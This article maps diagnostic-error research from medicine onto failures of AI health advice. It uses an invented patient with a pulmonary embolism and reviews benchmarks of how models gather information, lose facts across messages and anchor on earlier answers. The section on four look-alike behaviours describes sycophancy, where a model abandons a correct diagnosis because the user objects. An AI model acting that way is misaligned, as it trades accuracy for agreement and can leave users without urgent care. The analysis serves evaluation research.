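# Classifying the failures of AI advice with the categories of diagnostic error research

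## How medicine classifies diagnostic errors

A diagnostic error is a missed, wrong or delayed diagnosis, or a failure in the process that leads to one. Such errors are common and hard to count. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory's *Diagnostic Error in Acute Care* (2010) reports a median rate of important missed diagnoses of 23.5% across 53 autopsy studies, though hospitals may order autopsies mainly when someone already doubts the diagnosis. Because most errors are never discovered, patient safety researchers have put much of their effort into collecting the known ones and sorting them by type, hoping that errors of the same type share a remedy.

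The same categories might also work for advice from language models, which are AI systems trained on text to produce written answers. People now ask these systems about their health, legal position and money. The bad answers often resemble diagnostic errors. For example, the model never asked which drugs the person takes, or it kept its first guess after the person gave it a good reason to drop it. This resemblance is weak evidence that the categories fit, because a doctor and a language model can make the same mistake for different reasons, and a remedy that helps one may then do nothing for the other. How far the comparison holds also depends on how sound the medical categories are, and some rest on much better evidence than others.

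### What counts as an error

Researchers have never agreed on one definition of diagnostic error. *Diagnostic error in internal medicine* (Graber, Franklin and Gordon, 2005) defines it by the result, judged in hindsight. A diagnosis is delayed if the doctor already had enough information to make it sooner, wrong if the doctor first made a different one, and missed if nobody ever made it. *Diagnostic Error in Medicine* (Schiff, Hasan and colleagues, 2009) also requires a mistake somewhere in the diagnostic process. *Improving Diagnosis in Health Care* (2015), by an expert committee of the US National Academies, defines error from the patient's perspective. An error occurs when clinicians fail to reach an accurate and timely explanation of the patient's health problem, or when they reach one but don't tell the patient.

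Hunter, Singareddy and Mundt (2024) point out in *Framing diagnostic error* that "error" is ambiguous. It can mean a departure from the truth, or a departure from what a competent doctor could have worked out from the information available at that stage. Early in a disease, what a competent doctor could work out can be far from the truth.

A bad process, a wrong diagnosis and harm to the patient do not always occur together either. Schiff, Kim and colleagues drew them as three overlapping circles in *Diagnosing Diagnosis Errors* (2005). A doctor who skips the physical examination of a patient with stomach pain has made a process error even if the diagnosis is right. If a patient dies of a heart attack without chest pain or any other warning, the diagnosis was missed without a process error. In the experience of Schiff and colleagues, most process errors do not make the patient worse off.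 The National Academies use the term "near miss" for a process failure that does not end in a diagnostic error. A test that marks only an adviser's final answer gives full credit for a near miss.

### One patient and seven steps

The 2005 chapter also introduced the DEER taxonomy (Diagnosis Error Evaluation and Research), a scheme for recording the step at which diagnosis failed and what went wrong there. Schiff and colleagues, who had reviewed more than 300 cases, took the idea from medication safety, where dividing the work into prescribing, transcribing, dispensing, administering and monitoring had helped people find where a drug error arose. Diagnosis is harder to divide because its steps overlap and repeat, but they settled on seven: access and presentation, history, physical examination, tests, assessment, referral, and follow-up.

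An invented patient, Ruth, shows what each step covers. She is 52 and has had mild asthma since childhood. Three weeks after a knee operation, she becomes short of breath and feels a stabbing pain in her side whenever she breathes in. She has a pulmonary embolism, a clot, usually formed in a leg, that has lodged in a lung artery. It can kill quickly, but doctors can treat it if somebody suspects it.

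Things can go wrong before Ruth meets a doctor. She may wait four days because she thinks her breathlessness is her asthma, or the clinic may have no appointment until next week. When she does see the doctor, he or she takes her history, which is her own account and her answers to questions. If the doctor never asks about recent surgery, the doctor doesn't learn the most useful fact in the case. This is missing data, meaning information that mattered and was available but that nobody asked for, supplied or used. DEER also has entries for facts that the doctor misunderstands, gives too little weight or fails to follow up. The physical examination has the same four entries. Ruth's left calf is swollen, and a doctor who listens only to her chest will miss it. A doctor who notices her fast pulse but attributes it to nerves has given it too little weight.

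The *Diagnosis Error Evaluation and Research (DEER) Taxonomy* (2023) is a short reference sheet from the Betsy Lehman Center, a patient-safety agency in Massachusetts. Its longest section covers tests and has twelve entries. A doctor may never order the scan that would show a blood clot, or may order the wrong scan. The laboratory may mix up two blood samples, or the radiologist may miss the clot on the scan. The radiologist may also report the clot on Friday evening, but nobody opens the report until Monday. The taxonomy lists this delay under tests, although most people would probably call it a failure of follow-up.

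Assessment is the step where the doctor turns findings into a judgement. The doctor may never think of a clot, or may think of it but give asthma too much weight. Schiff and colleagues added separate entries for urgency because naming the exact disease often matters less than judging how urgent the illness is. A doctor who wrongly suspects pneumonia but sends Ruth to hospital within the hour has helped her more than one who suspects a clot but books a scan for next week. The second doctor has under-triaged her, which means advising less urgent care than the case needs.

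Referral fails if the doctor does not refer Ruth, the hospital cannot fit her in, or the specialist's opinion never gets back to the doctor. Follow-up fails if she goes home with a stronger inhaler and nobody checks on her. The doctor can help guard against this by telling her which changes should bring her back, how soon and where to go, which is called safety netting. The 2023 sheet has an entry for findings that clinicians fail to pass on to one another but none for findings that they fail to explain to the patient, even though failing to explain is half of the National Academies' definition of diagnostic error.

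### Where doctors report that diagnosis fails

For the 2009 study, Schiff and colleagues asked doctors to describe three diagnostic errors they had made or seen. They collected 669 cases from 310 clinicians and kept 583 after removing reports that had too little detail, showed no clear diagnostic error or concerned only medication. Testing accounted for 44% of the errors, assessment for 32%, history and physical examination for 10% each, and referral for 3%. The most common specific error was failing to consider the right diagnosis or considering it late, at 19%. Failing to order a needed test and misreading a test each accounted for about 11%.

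The mix of errors varies slightly with severity and more with the disease. Among the 162 errors that the doctors rated as major (death, permanent disability or a near-fatal event), failures of assessment were about as common as failures of testing, at 43% and 42%. When doctors missed a pulmonary embolism, as in Ruth's case, 46% of the errors were failures to consider it in time. For cancers, the most common failures were in ordering and reading tests.

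These shares are not reliable as rates, because the survey used a convenience sample (whoever was easy to reach). Nearly two thirds of the cases came from doctors at hospital lectures on diagnostic error, who had 10 to 12 minutes to write and would tend to recall vivid cases. In 68% of the cases, the reporting doctor had watched somebody else make the error. An onlooker can notice a missing scan more easily than an unasked question, so the survey probably overstates errors in testing and understates errors in history-taking. The published percentages leave only about 1% of cases for access and follow-up combined, which is also doubtful because doctors seldom hear about patients who never came or never came back. Schiff and colleagues had no medical records to check the reports against.

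The two largest categories are also hard to separate. If a doctor does not order a test because the diagnosis never came to mind, the case could fit either one. The researchers chose whichever step seemed to have contributed most. When two of them independently coded the same 60 cases, their agreement on the step had a kappa of 0.58, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect.

The proportions differ when cases are collected in other ways. Schiff, Volodarskaya and colleagues (2022), in *Characteristics of Disease-Specific and Generic Diagnostic Pitfalls*, coded 836 cases, most of them from malpractice claims and specialists' focus groups. Testing again accounted for the most errors, with 503 of 1,208, but assessment was well behind, with 260. A Swiss study, *Incidence, contributing factors, and predictors of diagnostic errors in medical inpatients* (2026), used patient records instead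 of doctors' memories. Two clinicians read the records of 347 hospital patients in random order and found a diagnostic error in 52. In 40 of these, the doctors had failed to consider the correct diagnosis. In 31 they had failed to order appropriate tests, and in 30 they had failed to act on a critical finding from the physical examination, although the examination step accounted for only 10% in the survey. The Swiss reviewers could assign several factors to one patient, so the percentages are not directly comparable. Still, failing to think of the right diagnosis ranks first or second in all three studies, and that seems a safer finding than any exact share.

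### Why it fails

After locating a failure, a reviewer still has to find its cause. Graber, Franklin and Gordon studied 100 diagnostic errors by internists, found through autopsies, quality reviews and voluntary reports. They read the records, interviewed the doctors where they could, and sorted the causes into three groups. No-fault causes are outside anyone's control, such as a disease that presents in an unusual way or a patient who misleads the doctor. System-related causes include bad procedures, inefficient processes and poor teamwork or communication. Cognitive causes are problems with the doctor's knowledge, information gathering or reasoning.

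Seven of the 100 cases had only no-fault causes. In the other 93, Graber and colleagues identified 548 factors, nearly six per case, which the Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory breaks down into 228 system-related and 320 cognitive. System factors contributed in 65% of cases and cognitive factors in 74%. Both were present in 46% of cases, while 19% had system factors without cognitive ones and 28% had cognitive factors without system ones. Faulty knowledge was uncommon. The most common single cause was premature closure, which means accepting a conclusion before checking it adequately or considering alternatives.

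The cognitive family has three subdivisions. Faulty knowledge means the doctor does not know the disease or lacks a skill such as reading a scan. Faulty data gathering means the doctor did not obtain a fact that mattered. Faulty synthesis, which includes premature closure, means the doctor had the facts but put them together badly or did not check the conclusion. Ruth's doctor might never have learned that surgery raises the risk of clots, might have known it but not asked about surgery, or might have asked, heard about the knee and still stopped at asthma.

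The finding about knowledge suggests that most doctors who got the diagnosis wrong knew enough to get it right, but it rests on reconstruction after the event. Braun, Zwaan and colleagues (2017) studied errors more directly in *Diagnostic errors by medical students*. They gave 88 students eight computer-based cases of breathlessness, logged which results each student opened, and asked for a written explanation after every diagnosis. The students got 304 of 704 cases wrong. Inadequate knowledge or skill accounted for about 41% of those errors and premature closure for 10%.

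Students know less than experienced internists, so some difference was likely. But Braun and colleagues also suggest that the 2005 team may have lacked the information to detect gaps in knowledge, and so classified them as premature closure. A doctor who does not know the alternative diagnosis cannot consider it, and in a written record this looks the same as stopping too early. The student data also show that one omission can have several causes. A student who skips the heart ultrasound may not know that the diagnosis requires it, may not realise that it matters for this patient, or may have stopped considering the disease it would reveal.

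Even the line between system and cognitive causes is unclear. If a nurse interrupts Ruth's doctor, who then forgets the question about surgery, the error could be given either label. Schiff and colleagues raise much the same problem and consider the distinction artificial in many ways.

The best-known terms for cognitive causes come from psychology. Pat Croskerry, an emergency physician in Canada, compiled a long list of biases, or predictable errors of judgement, and Croskerry and Nimmo (2011) link diagnostic error to a model of fast and slow thinking. In fast thinking, a doctor recognises a pattern almost by reflex, such as seeing breathlessness with pain in the jaw and left shoulder as a heart attack. In slow thinking, the doctor works through the alternatives one by one. Doctors use both but mostly start with fast thinking, which is usually right. Many of the biases on such lists are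 fast judgements that nobody went back to check. Slow thinking also fails, because it strains a limited working memory, as UCSF's *Primer 3* (2025) notes. One proposed remedy based on the model is cognitive forcing, in which a rule or prompt makes the adviser stop and look for alternatives.

Four of the labels apply easily to an adviser that works only in words. The Betsy Lehman Center's *Cognitive Errors Taxonomy* (2023) also includes all four, with slightly different wording.

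| Label | Meaning | In Ruth's case |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | Holding to an early impression or a supplied opinion more firmly than later evidence warrants | The doctor keeps to asthma after the inhaler has done nothing |
| Framing effect | A change of advice that comes from wording when the facts are the same | Ruth adds "it's probably just my asthma", and the doctor drops the idea of a scan |
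| Premature closure | Accepting a conclusion before checking it adequately or considering alternatives | The doctor settles on asthma without looking at her legs |
| Search satisficing | Ending the search for information once one plausible explanation turns up | An X-ray shows a small patch of infection, and the doctor looks no further |

The labels overlap. The UCSF list puts anchoring and premature closure in a single entry, and a doctor who settles on asthma too early will often defend that diagnosis later.

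### Where and why

A DEER code therefore records where the diagnostic process failed, while a bias label gives a possible reason. Schiff and colleagues compared identifying where the process failed to locating a disease in the body, and what went wrong to the lesion found there. The 2022 team had to add a second scheme to record reasons as well.

Labels that name a bias deserve less trust than labels that name a failed step in the diagnostic process. A reviewer can look up whether anyone ordered a scan, but has to infer what a physician was thinking. The Pennsylvania Patient Safety Advisory describes a patient who came to an emergency department on two consecutive days with chest pain and breathlessness, was sent home each time with a diagnosis of a respiratory infection, and later died. The coroner's preliminary finding was a pulmonary embolism. The reviewers wrote that the physician "may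 have anchored" on the infection. Their caution is justified, because experts who look at the same case often disagree about which bias to name.

It is easier to locate where in the diagnostic process a language model went wrong than where a clinician did, because the transcript shows which questions the model asked and which it left out. The cause of the error is harder to establish. There is at best a reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards its answer, and that text may not reflect what produced the answer.

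Evaluators still use the bias labels. *Development of a Framework for Evaluating Large Language Model Safety and Reliability* (2026) reports failure rates for "anchoring bias susceptibility" of 6.9% for DeepSeek R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 9.7% for Gemini 3 Pro, all now older models. An answer counted as a failure if it scored low on even one scoring dimension. The rates therefore measure how often these models did badly on cases tagged for anchoring, but they do not show that anchoring was the cause.

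### Five steps for a language model

DEER's seven steps suit a clinic, but a language model can't do physical examinations or laboratory tests. Most of its job is telling the person what to do, which DEER barely covers. Five steps fit a language model better: gather, weigh, close, act and hand over.

To gather information, the model starts with whatever the person typed, perhaps with a photograph or test report attached. It can ask for more or answer at once. If Ruth writes that her asthma is worse and leaves out the operation, she will probably mention it only if the model asks. Researchers often test models on vignettes, which are short written cases. A vignette that already contains all the relevant facts skips the information-gathering step.

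In the weighing step, the model compares possible explanations with the facts it has. Anchoring and framing effects would show up here. Early evidence parallels the 2005 finding on knowledge. In *Multiple large language models versus experienced physicians in diagnosing challenging cases* (2025), raters sorted 928 wrong answers from seven models. Lack of knowledge explained 32.3% of the errors of Gemini 1.0 Pro and 19.3% of those of GPT-3.5 Turbo, both weak models even then. It explained 4.2% of the errors of the stronger GPT-4o and none of those of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3 Opus. More than 90% of those three models' errors came from ignoring or misreading key clues in the case. *Stepwise Diagnostic Evaluation of Chinese Large Language Models* (2026) reports related patterns, including a tendency to prefer a common disease after recognising clues to a rare one, and neglect of negative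 findings such as a normal blood test.

Closure happens when the model commits to a conclusion. A doctor can keep a diagnosis provisional for days while results come in, but a chatbot usually gives its conclusion in its first reply about a problem. Premature closure and search satisficing can therefore both happen before the person sends a second message.

The model acts by recommending what to do and how soon. It makes an error of omission when it leaves out a needed action, such as telling Ruth to go to hospital now. A harmful recommendation is an error of commission, such as advising a week in bed, which makes clots more likely. Under-triage belongs to this step, whatever the model's diagnosis.

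Handing over is the step at which Ruth reads the answer and decides what to do with it. She may misunderstand good advice, or she may follow bad advice because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's advice without enough checking. Safety netting probably matters more for a chatbot than for a clinic, because a clinic can ring her the next morning, while a chatbot usually can't contact her until she writes again.

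## Missing information: what the model does not ask for

The model can fail to account for Ruth's knee operation in three ways. When she types that her asthma is worse, it may answer without asking her anything, or ask only about pollen, pets and inhalers. Or she may mention the operation in her second message, and the model ignores it. She gets the same bad advice each time, so marking only the final answer doesn't show which failure occurred. The failures need different remedies, though. Asking more questions might help in the first case, but not in the third, where the model already has the fact.

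If the model never asks for a fact, DEER counts the case as missing data or, where the model can order tests, as a test not ordered. DEER has an entry for ordering the wrong test, such as the wrong scan, but none for asking the wrong questions about a patient's history, so a doctor who asks Ruth ten questions about pollen gets the same code as one who asks nothing. If the model has a fact but ignores it, the case fits the history entries for information that gets too little weight or no follow-up. If that fact is a test result, the closest entry is a misread result.

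### Twenty blood cancers in three rounds

OncoRounds, a test published in July 2026, provides the most detailed record of what models request. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (Braitsch, Schmalbrock et al., 2026) tests 32 models on 20 invented blood-cancer cases. Each case has three rounds, which cover a first outpatient visit, the first week on a hospital ward, and the planning of long-term treatment. At every turn the model either requests one piece of information or commits to an answer consisting of a diagnosis, a list of alternatives and a treatment plan. Biopsies become available in the second round, and genetic results and the details of earlier treatment only in the third.

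GPT-5 Mini, a smaller model, matches each request to an item in the case file. Five copies then mark the answers by majority vote. Their marks agreed well with those of the haematologist who wrote the cases (weighted kappa 0.80).

Claude Opus 4.6 had the highest overall accuracy, at 68.1%, and Llama 3.3 70B the lowest, at 40.2%. Overall accuracy is the average of three scores, and the models did better on diagnosis (66.6% on average) than on treatment (58.8%) or listing alternatives (43.6%). All 32 models came out by February 2026, and the leading developers have since replaced theirs.

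The models made fewer requests as the cases went on, averaging 7.5 in the first round, 4.2 in the second and 1.8 in the third. They obtained about 57% of the available information in each of the first two rounds but only 25.7% in the third, which contains the genetic results that guide treatment. Several models requested one or two items and then answered. Average scores also fell, from 58.0% in the first round to 51.2% in the third, but this is hard to interpret because the third round requires a much more exact diagnosis. Completely wrong diagnoses fell from 17.0% to 11.6%.

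All three failures appear in the transcripts. In one case, Kimi K2 Thinking diagnosed septic shock from pneumonia without requesting any blood tests, and so missed an acute leukaemia. In a later round of the same case, Qwen3 Next 80B diagnosed one subtype of leukaemia despite having cell marker results that were strong evidence against it.

Requests for the wrong thing are harder to count because some failed requests were reasonable. Of all requests, 58.8% returned the requested information, 17.2% were invalid, 15.2% were for something not yet available in that round, and 8.8% returned a pointer to a similar item. Asking for a genetic result in the first round, for example, is early but sensible. According to its reasoning trace, Qwen3 Next 80B also requested fibrinogen and D-dimer, two clotting measures, and the system replied that it had already supplied the clotting results, although those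 included neither.

### Whether asking more would help

Across the 32 models, the share of available information that a model obtained correlated with its overall accuracy at 0.69. Braitsch and colleagues conclude that the main limit on these models is a failure to seek information rather than a lack of medical knowledge. The correlation alone can't establish that, because it compares different models, and a better model may be better at both obtaining information and using it. For example, a model that can identify which mutation decides the treatment is more likely to request the genetic panel and to interpret it correctly. Newer models were also more accurate, with a correlation of 0.51 between release date and accuracy, so general progress could have improved both information gathering and accuracy.

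Individual models show how loose the link is. Claude Opus 4.5 made 7.6 requests per round and Claude Sonnet 4.6 made 4.3, yet they scored 64.9% and 64.8%. GLM 4.7 made 5.6 and scored 50.3%. (These counts include failed requests, so they are only a rough guide to how much each model learned.)

Asking for more information must have some effect on scores in OncoRounds, since full marks in the third round often require genetic details that a model can get only by requesting them. The size of that effect is unknown. The measure also counts every item equally, so a model that skips the one decisive test looks better than one that skips three irrelevant tests. Even an excellent doctor would not request everything.

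The 20 cases are deliberately hard, involving cancers that have come back, resisted treatment or followed a transplant. They provide good evidence that the failure exists and is widespread, because all 32 models made fewer requests in each round than in the round before. They can't show how often models fail to ask about ordinary complaints, or reliably rank two models whose scores differ by a point or two. No doctors took the test, so it is unclear whether obtaining a quarter of the information in the third round is much worse than what a haematologist would do. It is safer to treat 68% as the best score among models released by February 2026, although Braitsch and colleagues treat it as a ceiling that larger models are unlikely to exceed.

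### Interviewing a simulated patient

Earlier tests found that models struggle when they must collect the facts themselves. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues cite a 2025 analysis of conversation logs in which people were 15 times more likely than models to ask follow-up questions. In AgentClinic, a simulated clinic first released in 2024, models that excelled on written medical exam questions did poorly, according to Braitsch and colleagues. CRAFT-MD (2025) compared diagnosis from a complete vignette with diagnosis through conversation with a simulated patient.

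MediQ, another 2024 test, let a model postpone its diagnosis and request missing facts. Its most useful result, as *Decide, Ask, or Defer* (2026) summarises it, is that directly prompting models to ask follow-up questions made their diagnoses worse. Those models are now old, but the result is a good reason not to conclude from OncoRounds that a model should just ask more questions.

*Hx2Dx* (Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues, November 2026) is a much larger test that comes closer to separating the quality of the questions from the quality of the reasoning. It turns 1,000 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations. The model under test starts with one sentence giving the patient's age, sex and reason for coming, then has up to 50 turns to question the patient or request examinations and tests. A second model plays the patient from a script and answers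 only what the first one asks. Test results come from the original report, and if the original doctors never did a test, the model is told that it is unavailable.

Each model also diagnosed the same cases with all the information supplied at the start. Finally, Ravenda and colleagues removed the diagnoses from the consultation transcripts of GLM 5.3 Flash, the best interviewer of the seven models, and asked the other six to diagnose the cases from those transcripts. The table shows how often each model reached a correct or partly correct diagnosis.

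| Model | Complete case | Own interview | GLM 5.3 Flash's interview |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.9% | 47.4% | 56.3% |
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 79.7% | 54.4% | (its own) |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.1% | 50.3% | 54.1% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 74.7% | 38.5% | 52.2% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 57.9% | 23.6% | 48.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 56.1% | 21.9% | 45.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 25.7% | 44.9% |

Every model lost 25 to 37 percentage points when it had to gather the facts itself. GPT-6 Luna ranked first of the seven at diagnosing complete cases but third when it did the interview, so a model that reasons well from facts is not necessarily as good at finding them. When given GLM's interview transcripts, the three weakest models recovered at least about two thirds of their losses. This is better evidence than the OncoRounds correlation because the diagnosing model stays the same and only the interview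 changes.

The experiment does not fully separate the effect of GLM's questions from that of its reasoning, because the transcripts include its written interpretations of X-rays and other images as well as the answers and results it obtained. A weak model may therefore have benefited from both. GLM was also far from a perfect interviewer. With its transcripts, GPT-6 Luna recovered only about a quarter of its loss and remained 27.6 points below its score on complete cases.

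For most models, consultations that ended in a wrong diagnosis lasted slightly longer than those that ended in a right one. GPT-6 Luna and Gemma 3 27B both used nearly all 50 turns, but their accuracy differed by more than 20 points. Ravenda and colleagues conclude that an interview's success depends on how well the questions distinguish between diseases, rather than on the number of questions. Most of their data fit this conclusion, although GLM also requested markedly more tests than any other model.

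The accuracy figures themselves are a poor guide to everyday advice, because the journal publishes unusual cases and none of the seven models is among the strongest now available. The complete version of a case also includes every test the original doctors chose to do, and sometimes one of those tests nearly settles the diagnosis. Much of the loss of accuracy may come from not ordering such a test, which a chatbot advising Ruth at home couldn't do anyway. But her kind of illness does seem difficult to diagnose. Lung disease had the lowest accuracy of the 16 specialties compared, averaging 26.9% across the seven models. Psychiatry, where diagnosis depends more on the patient's own account, reached 51.3%, but with only 18 cases.

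Other recent tests try to measure the interview directly. *KlinikeBench* (2026) checks whether the model asked about the topics that clinicians had decided were required. This avoids OncoRounds' problem of treating every fact as equally important. *DiagTrace* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) built 510 cases from published reports and tested four models on 225 of them. It found trade-offs between how much of the evidence a model collected, how closely it followed the order in the original report, and how many turns it used. Following the original order is a doubtful goal, since the first doctors may not have collected the evidence in the best order.

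Models can interview real patients reasonably well in systems designed for the purpose. In *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI*, Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues (2026) tested AMIE, a Google system built on Gemini 2.5 Pro, with 100 patients of a Boston clinic between April and November 2025. AMIE keeps a running list of possible diagnoses and missing facts, which it uses to choose its questions. Before giving an assessment, it summarises the information it has gathered and invites the patient to correct it. Its list of possible diagnoses included the eventual diagnosis in 90% of cases. Evaluators who did not know which lists came from AMIE found no significant difference in quality between its lists and those of the clinicians who saw the patients.

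The study had no comparison group that talked to a version without the list of missing facts, so it can't show how much the list helped. The patients were probably easier to diagnose than those in the journal's case reports, because each had a single main complaint and clinic staff had already decided that none needed emergency care.

### Facts that arrive over several messages

A model can also go wrong when the user volunteers every fact, if the facts arrive one at a time. In *LLMs Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2026) split tasks such as writing code, querying a database and solving school maths problems into small pieces. A simulated user revealed at most one piece per message. In a maths problem about the profit on a house, for example, the purchase price, the cost of repairs and the rise in value came in separate messages.

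The study covered 15 models from 2024 and 2025, including GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro, in more than 200,000 simulated conversations. Splitting each task over several messages lowered performance by an average of 39% compared with giving the whole task at once. When the same pieces arrived together as a list in a single message, the models kept about 95% of their original performance, so the rewording accounts for little of the loss. In a smaller experiment with GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, splitting the task over just two messages caused a large drop.

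The models had mostly become less consistent rather than less able. Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times. Scores near the top of the range fell by only about 16%, but the gap between good and bad runs of the same task more than doubled. A person asking for advice sees only one run and can't tell whether it is a good or bad one.

Newer models still show the problem. *What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, September 2026) repeated the test with five models. On a 100-point scale, GPT-5.6 Luna lost 13.7 points and Grok 4.5 lost 16.4, only modestly less than the 19.3 lost by the much older GPT-4o. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) tested models that look up documents before they answer. Some of these systems found the evidence they needed and then failed to use it as the conversation went on, but at least one model kept nearly all its single-message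 performance, so the failure is common but avoidable.

None of the six tasks that Laban and colleagues used is medical, and real people don't divide their problems into neat pieces and may leave facts out. But Ruth's conversation would be similar, since she would mention her breathlessness in the first message and her operation in the third.

### Why it happens

One suggested cause is that models lose track of facts in long conversations. Braitsch and colleagues propose this for the third round of OncoRounds, where a case record can exceed 10,000 tokens (the words and word pieces a model processes). Models tend to retrieve information poorly from the middle of a long text. Length can't explain everything, because most of the conversations that Laban and colleagues ran stayed under 8,000 tokens, and problems appeared with as few as two messages. In their experiments, restating all the facts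 in a final message helped, but the models still did worse than when they received the whole task at the start. Forgetting alone would not explain that gap, since every fact had just been repeated.

Forgetting is an even weaker explanation for unasked questions. A model might overlook a genetic result from 20 messages ago, but that doesn't explain why it never requests a new one. Braitsch and colleagues could have tested their idea directly by rerunning the third round with a short summary in place of the full record, but they did not.

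The model's own earlier replies are a better-tested cause. A chatbot's previous answers stay in the conversation, and the model processes them again each time it responds. If its first reply to Ruth discussed asthma at length, that reply is part of its input when she mentions her knee. *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?* (2026) found that removing a model's past replies restored some of its lost performance on maths problems. Li and colleagues replaced the earlier replies with the single word "Acknowledged" and had the model write its final answer again. On tasks with a right or wrong answer, this fixed 303 of 595 failures but turned 195 of 1,329 successes into failures.

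To check whether the benefit came from shorter conversations, Li and colleagues repeated the word until each replacement was as long as the original reply. The benefit hardly changed (6.8 points instead of 6.9, in a subset of 264 conversations), so the content of the replies mattered, not just their length. However, the average gain over all conversations was only 2.7 points, which is small compared with losses of 14 to 22 points. The gain also varied greatly between models, and DeepSeek V3.2 did much worse without its earlier replies.

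Part of the loss may come from the test itself. *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) points out that the simulated users rarely correct a model that makes a wrong assumption, so its reading of the task drifts further from what the user meant. Much of the lost performance was recovered when a second system rewrote the user's messages to make the intention clear. Real users might object sooner, but only if they can see that the assumption is wrong. Ruth, who thinks she has asthma, would not object to a model that assumes the same.

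Training may explain both the unasked questions and the unused facts. Braitsch and colleagues and Ravenda and colleagues both suggest that because exam questions and published cases usually present the relevant facts already selected, a model trained on them gets few examples of how somebody decided what to find out. Chen, Wu and Leskovec (2026) come closest to testing this in *Found in Conversation*. They trained small open models, with 3 to 14 billion parameters, to respond to a task spread over several messages as they would if they had received it all at once. The models then reached 92% to 100% of their single-message performance. This shows that training can largely remove the problem in small models, though it doesn't prove that a lack of such training caused it. The result also concerns facts that the user eventually supplies, and it is harder for a model to work out which fact is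 missing.

Training may also reward models for answering at once. Ravenda and colleagues note that most training rewards a correct final answer to a complete problem but not a good question. Some indirect evidence suggests that answering early hurts performance. In Laban and colleagues' conversations with Llama 3.1 8B, the average score was 16.1 when the model first attempted an answer in the opening fifth of the conversation and 39.7 when it waited until the last fifth. Some of that difference could come from the tasks, if the ones the model answers early are also harder.

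If the reward had only taught models a habit of answering too soon, an instruction might be enough to correct it, but instructions have helped little so far. When Laban and colleagues told models in advance that the user would probably reveal the task gradually, performance rose by about 1%. In MediQ, instructions to ask questions made performance worse. Those older models seem to have lacked the skill to choose questions as well as the inclination to ask them. Ravenda and colleagues propose rewarding each question for how much diagnostic information it produces, but they have not yet trained a model that way.

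## Anchoring on a first impression or on the user's opinion

Suppose the model does learn about Ruth's knee operation. It can still anchor on asthma by giving the operation too little weight.

Odds show how much an anchored adviser underweights a finding. Say an adviser starts with a 10% chance that Ruth has a clot, which is odds of 1:9. A finding's likelihood ratio is how many times more common the finding is among people with the disease than among people without it. If recent surgery has a ratio of 9 (an invented figure), the adviser should multiply the odds by 9, which gives 9:9, or a 50% chance. An anchored adviser who treats the ratio as 3 gets 3:9, or a 25% chance.

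The anchored adviser has moved its estimate in the right direction, so it appears to have taken the operation into account. *A Proposed Rubric for Evaluating Expressed Clinical Reasoning* (2026) gives an answer like this three points out of five. Keeping a diagnosis is not always anchoring, though. A finding with a ratio of 1.2 should raise the chance of a clot only from 10% to about 12%, so an adviser would be right to still think asthma more likely. An adviser can also update too much. If Ruth says "I really don't think it's a clot" and gives no reason, the ratio is close to 1, so the estimate should hardly change.

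### Four behaviours that look alike

If the model tells Ruth that she has asthma, there are at least four possible reasons besides a lack of facts. It may have given that diagnosis in its first reply and kept to it. It may have copied the idea from her message. It may have suggested a clot and then changed its answer when she objected, which is sycophancy, or agreeing in order to please. Or her wording may have made the symptom sound mild, if she wrote "a bit breathless" where another patient would have written "struggling for breath". A single transcript seldom shows which reason applies, but an experiment that changes one thing at a time can.

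| Behaviour | What the experimenter changes | What stays the same |
|---|---|---|
| Holding to its own early answer | Whether the model can see that answer | The facts and the question |
| Copying what the user supplied | Whether the prompt includes the user's diagnoses or plans | The case, and an instruction to analyse it independently |
| Sycophancy | Whether the user objects, and which diagnosis the user prefers | The facts |
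| Reacting to wording | How the prompt describes a fact | The fact itself |

Early tests did not separate the possible reasons for a model's wrong answer. BiasMedQA, which Schmidgall and colleagues released in February 2024, took medical exam questions and added a sentence pointing towards a wrong answer, such as a remark that a recent patient with similar symptoms had a different disease. Accuracy fell, and Braitsch and colleagues report that the size of the drop varied between model families. A model could choose the wrong answer because it copied the remark, deferred to it or treated it as real evidence, and the score would be the same in each case.

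### The model's own earlier answer

In *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025) tested whether models hold to their own answers by asking them to choose between two latitudes for a city. Each model then received advice, supposedly from another model with a stated accuracy, and could change its answer. In half of the conditions the prompt showed the model its first answer, and in the other half it showed "xx" instead. Gemma 3 12B, a small open model, changed its answer 13.1% of the time when the first answer was shown and 32.5% of the time when it was hidden.

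Some of this stubbornness is harmless, because a model that answers afresh will sometimes pick the other option by chance, and seeing its first answer removes that noise. But a model that is too attached to its answer can also be too sensitive to criticism. Kumaran and colleagues also found that the models gave far more weight to advice that contradicted them than to advice that agreed with them, which the odds calculation does not justify.

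Zeng and Zhang (2026), in *Large language models exhibit unreliable updating of clinical judgment*, ran a medical version with intensive-care records. Their main model, Qwen3-8B, estimated the risk that a patient would need a ventilator within 24 hours. The prompt contained the patient's current data and an earlier estimate, which the researchers set between 10% and 90%. With the data unchanged, raising the earlier estimate from 10% to 90% raised the model's new estimate by 26 percentage points on average. In a second group of patients, for whom the model predicted the use of drugs that support blood pressure, the average increase was 24 points.

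The earlier estimate should have mattered little, because the model already had nearly all the data that such an estimate could be based on. The researchers scheduled every assessment within 24 hours of admission to intensive care, and the summary of current data covered the preceding 24 hours. However, Qwen3-8B barely beat chance without an earlier estimate, scoring 0.545 on a measure where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A model that predicts risk this poorly may rely on any number in the prompt, and a stronger model might not.

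Qwen3-8B was not slow to update in general. When Zeng and Zhang made the breathing measurements much worse, its estimate rose by 45 points, but a matching improvement lowered an already high estimate by only 26. In the more natural test, where models saw their own actual earlier estimates, the average error grew in all eight models, but only by 0.4 to 3.6 points. Zeng and Zhang warn against interpreting any of these results as human-like anchoring.

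### Wrong diagnoses that persist

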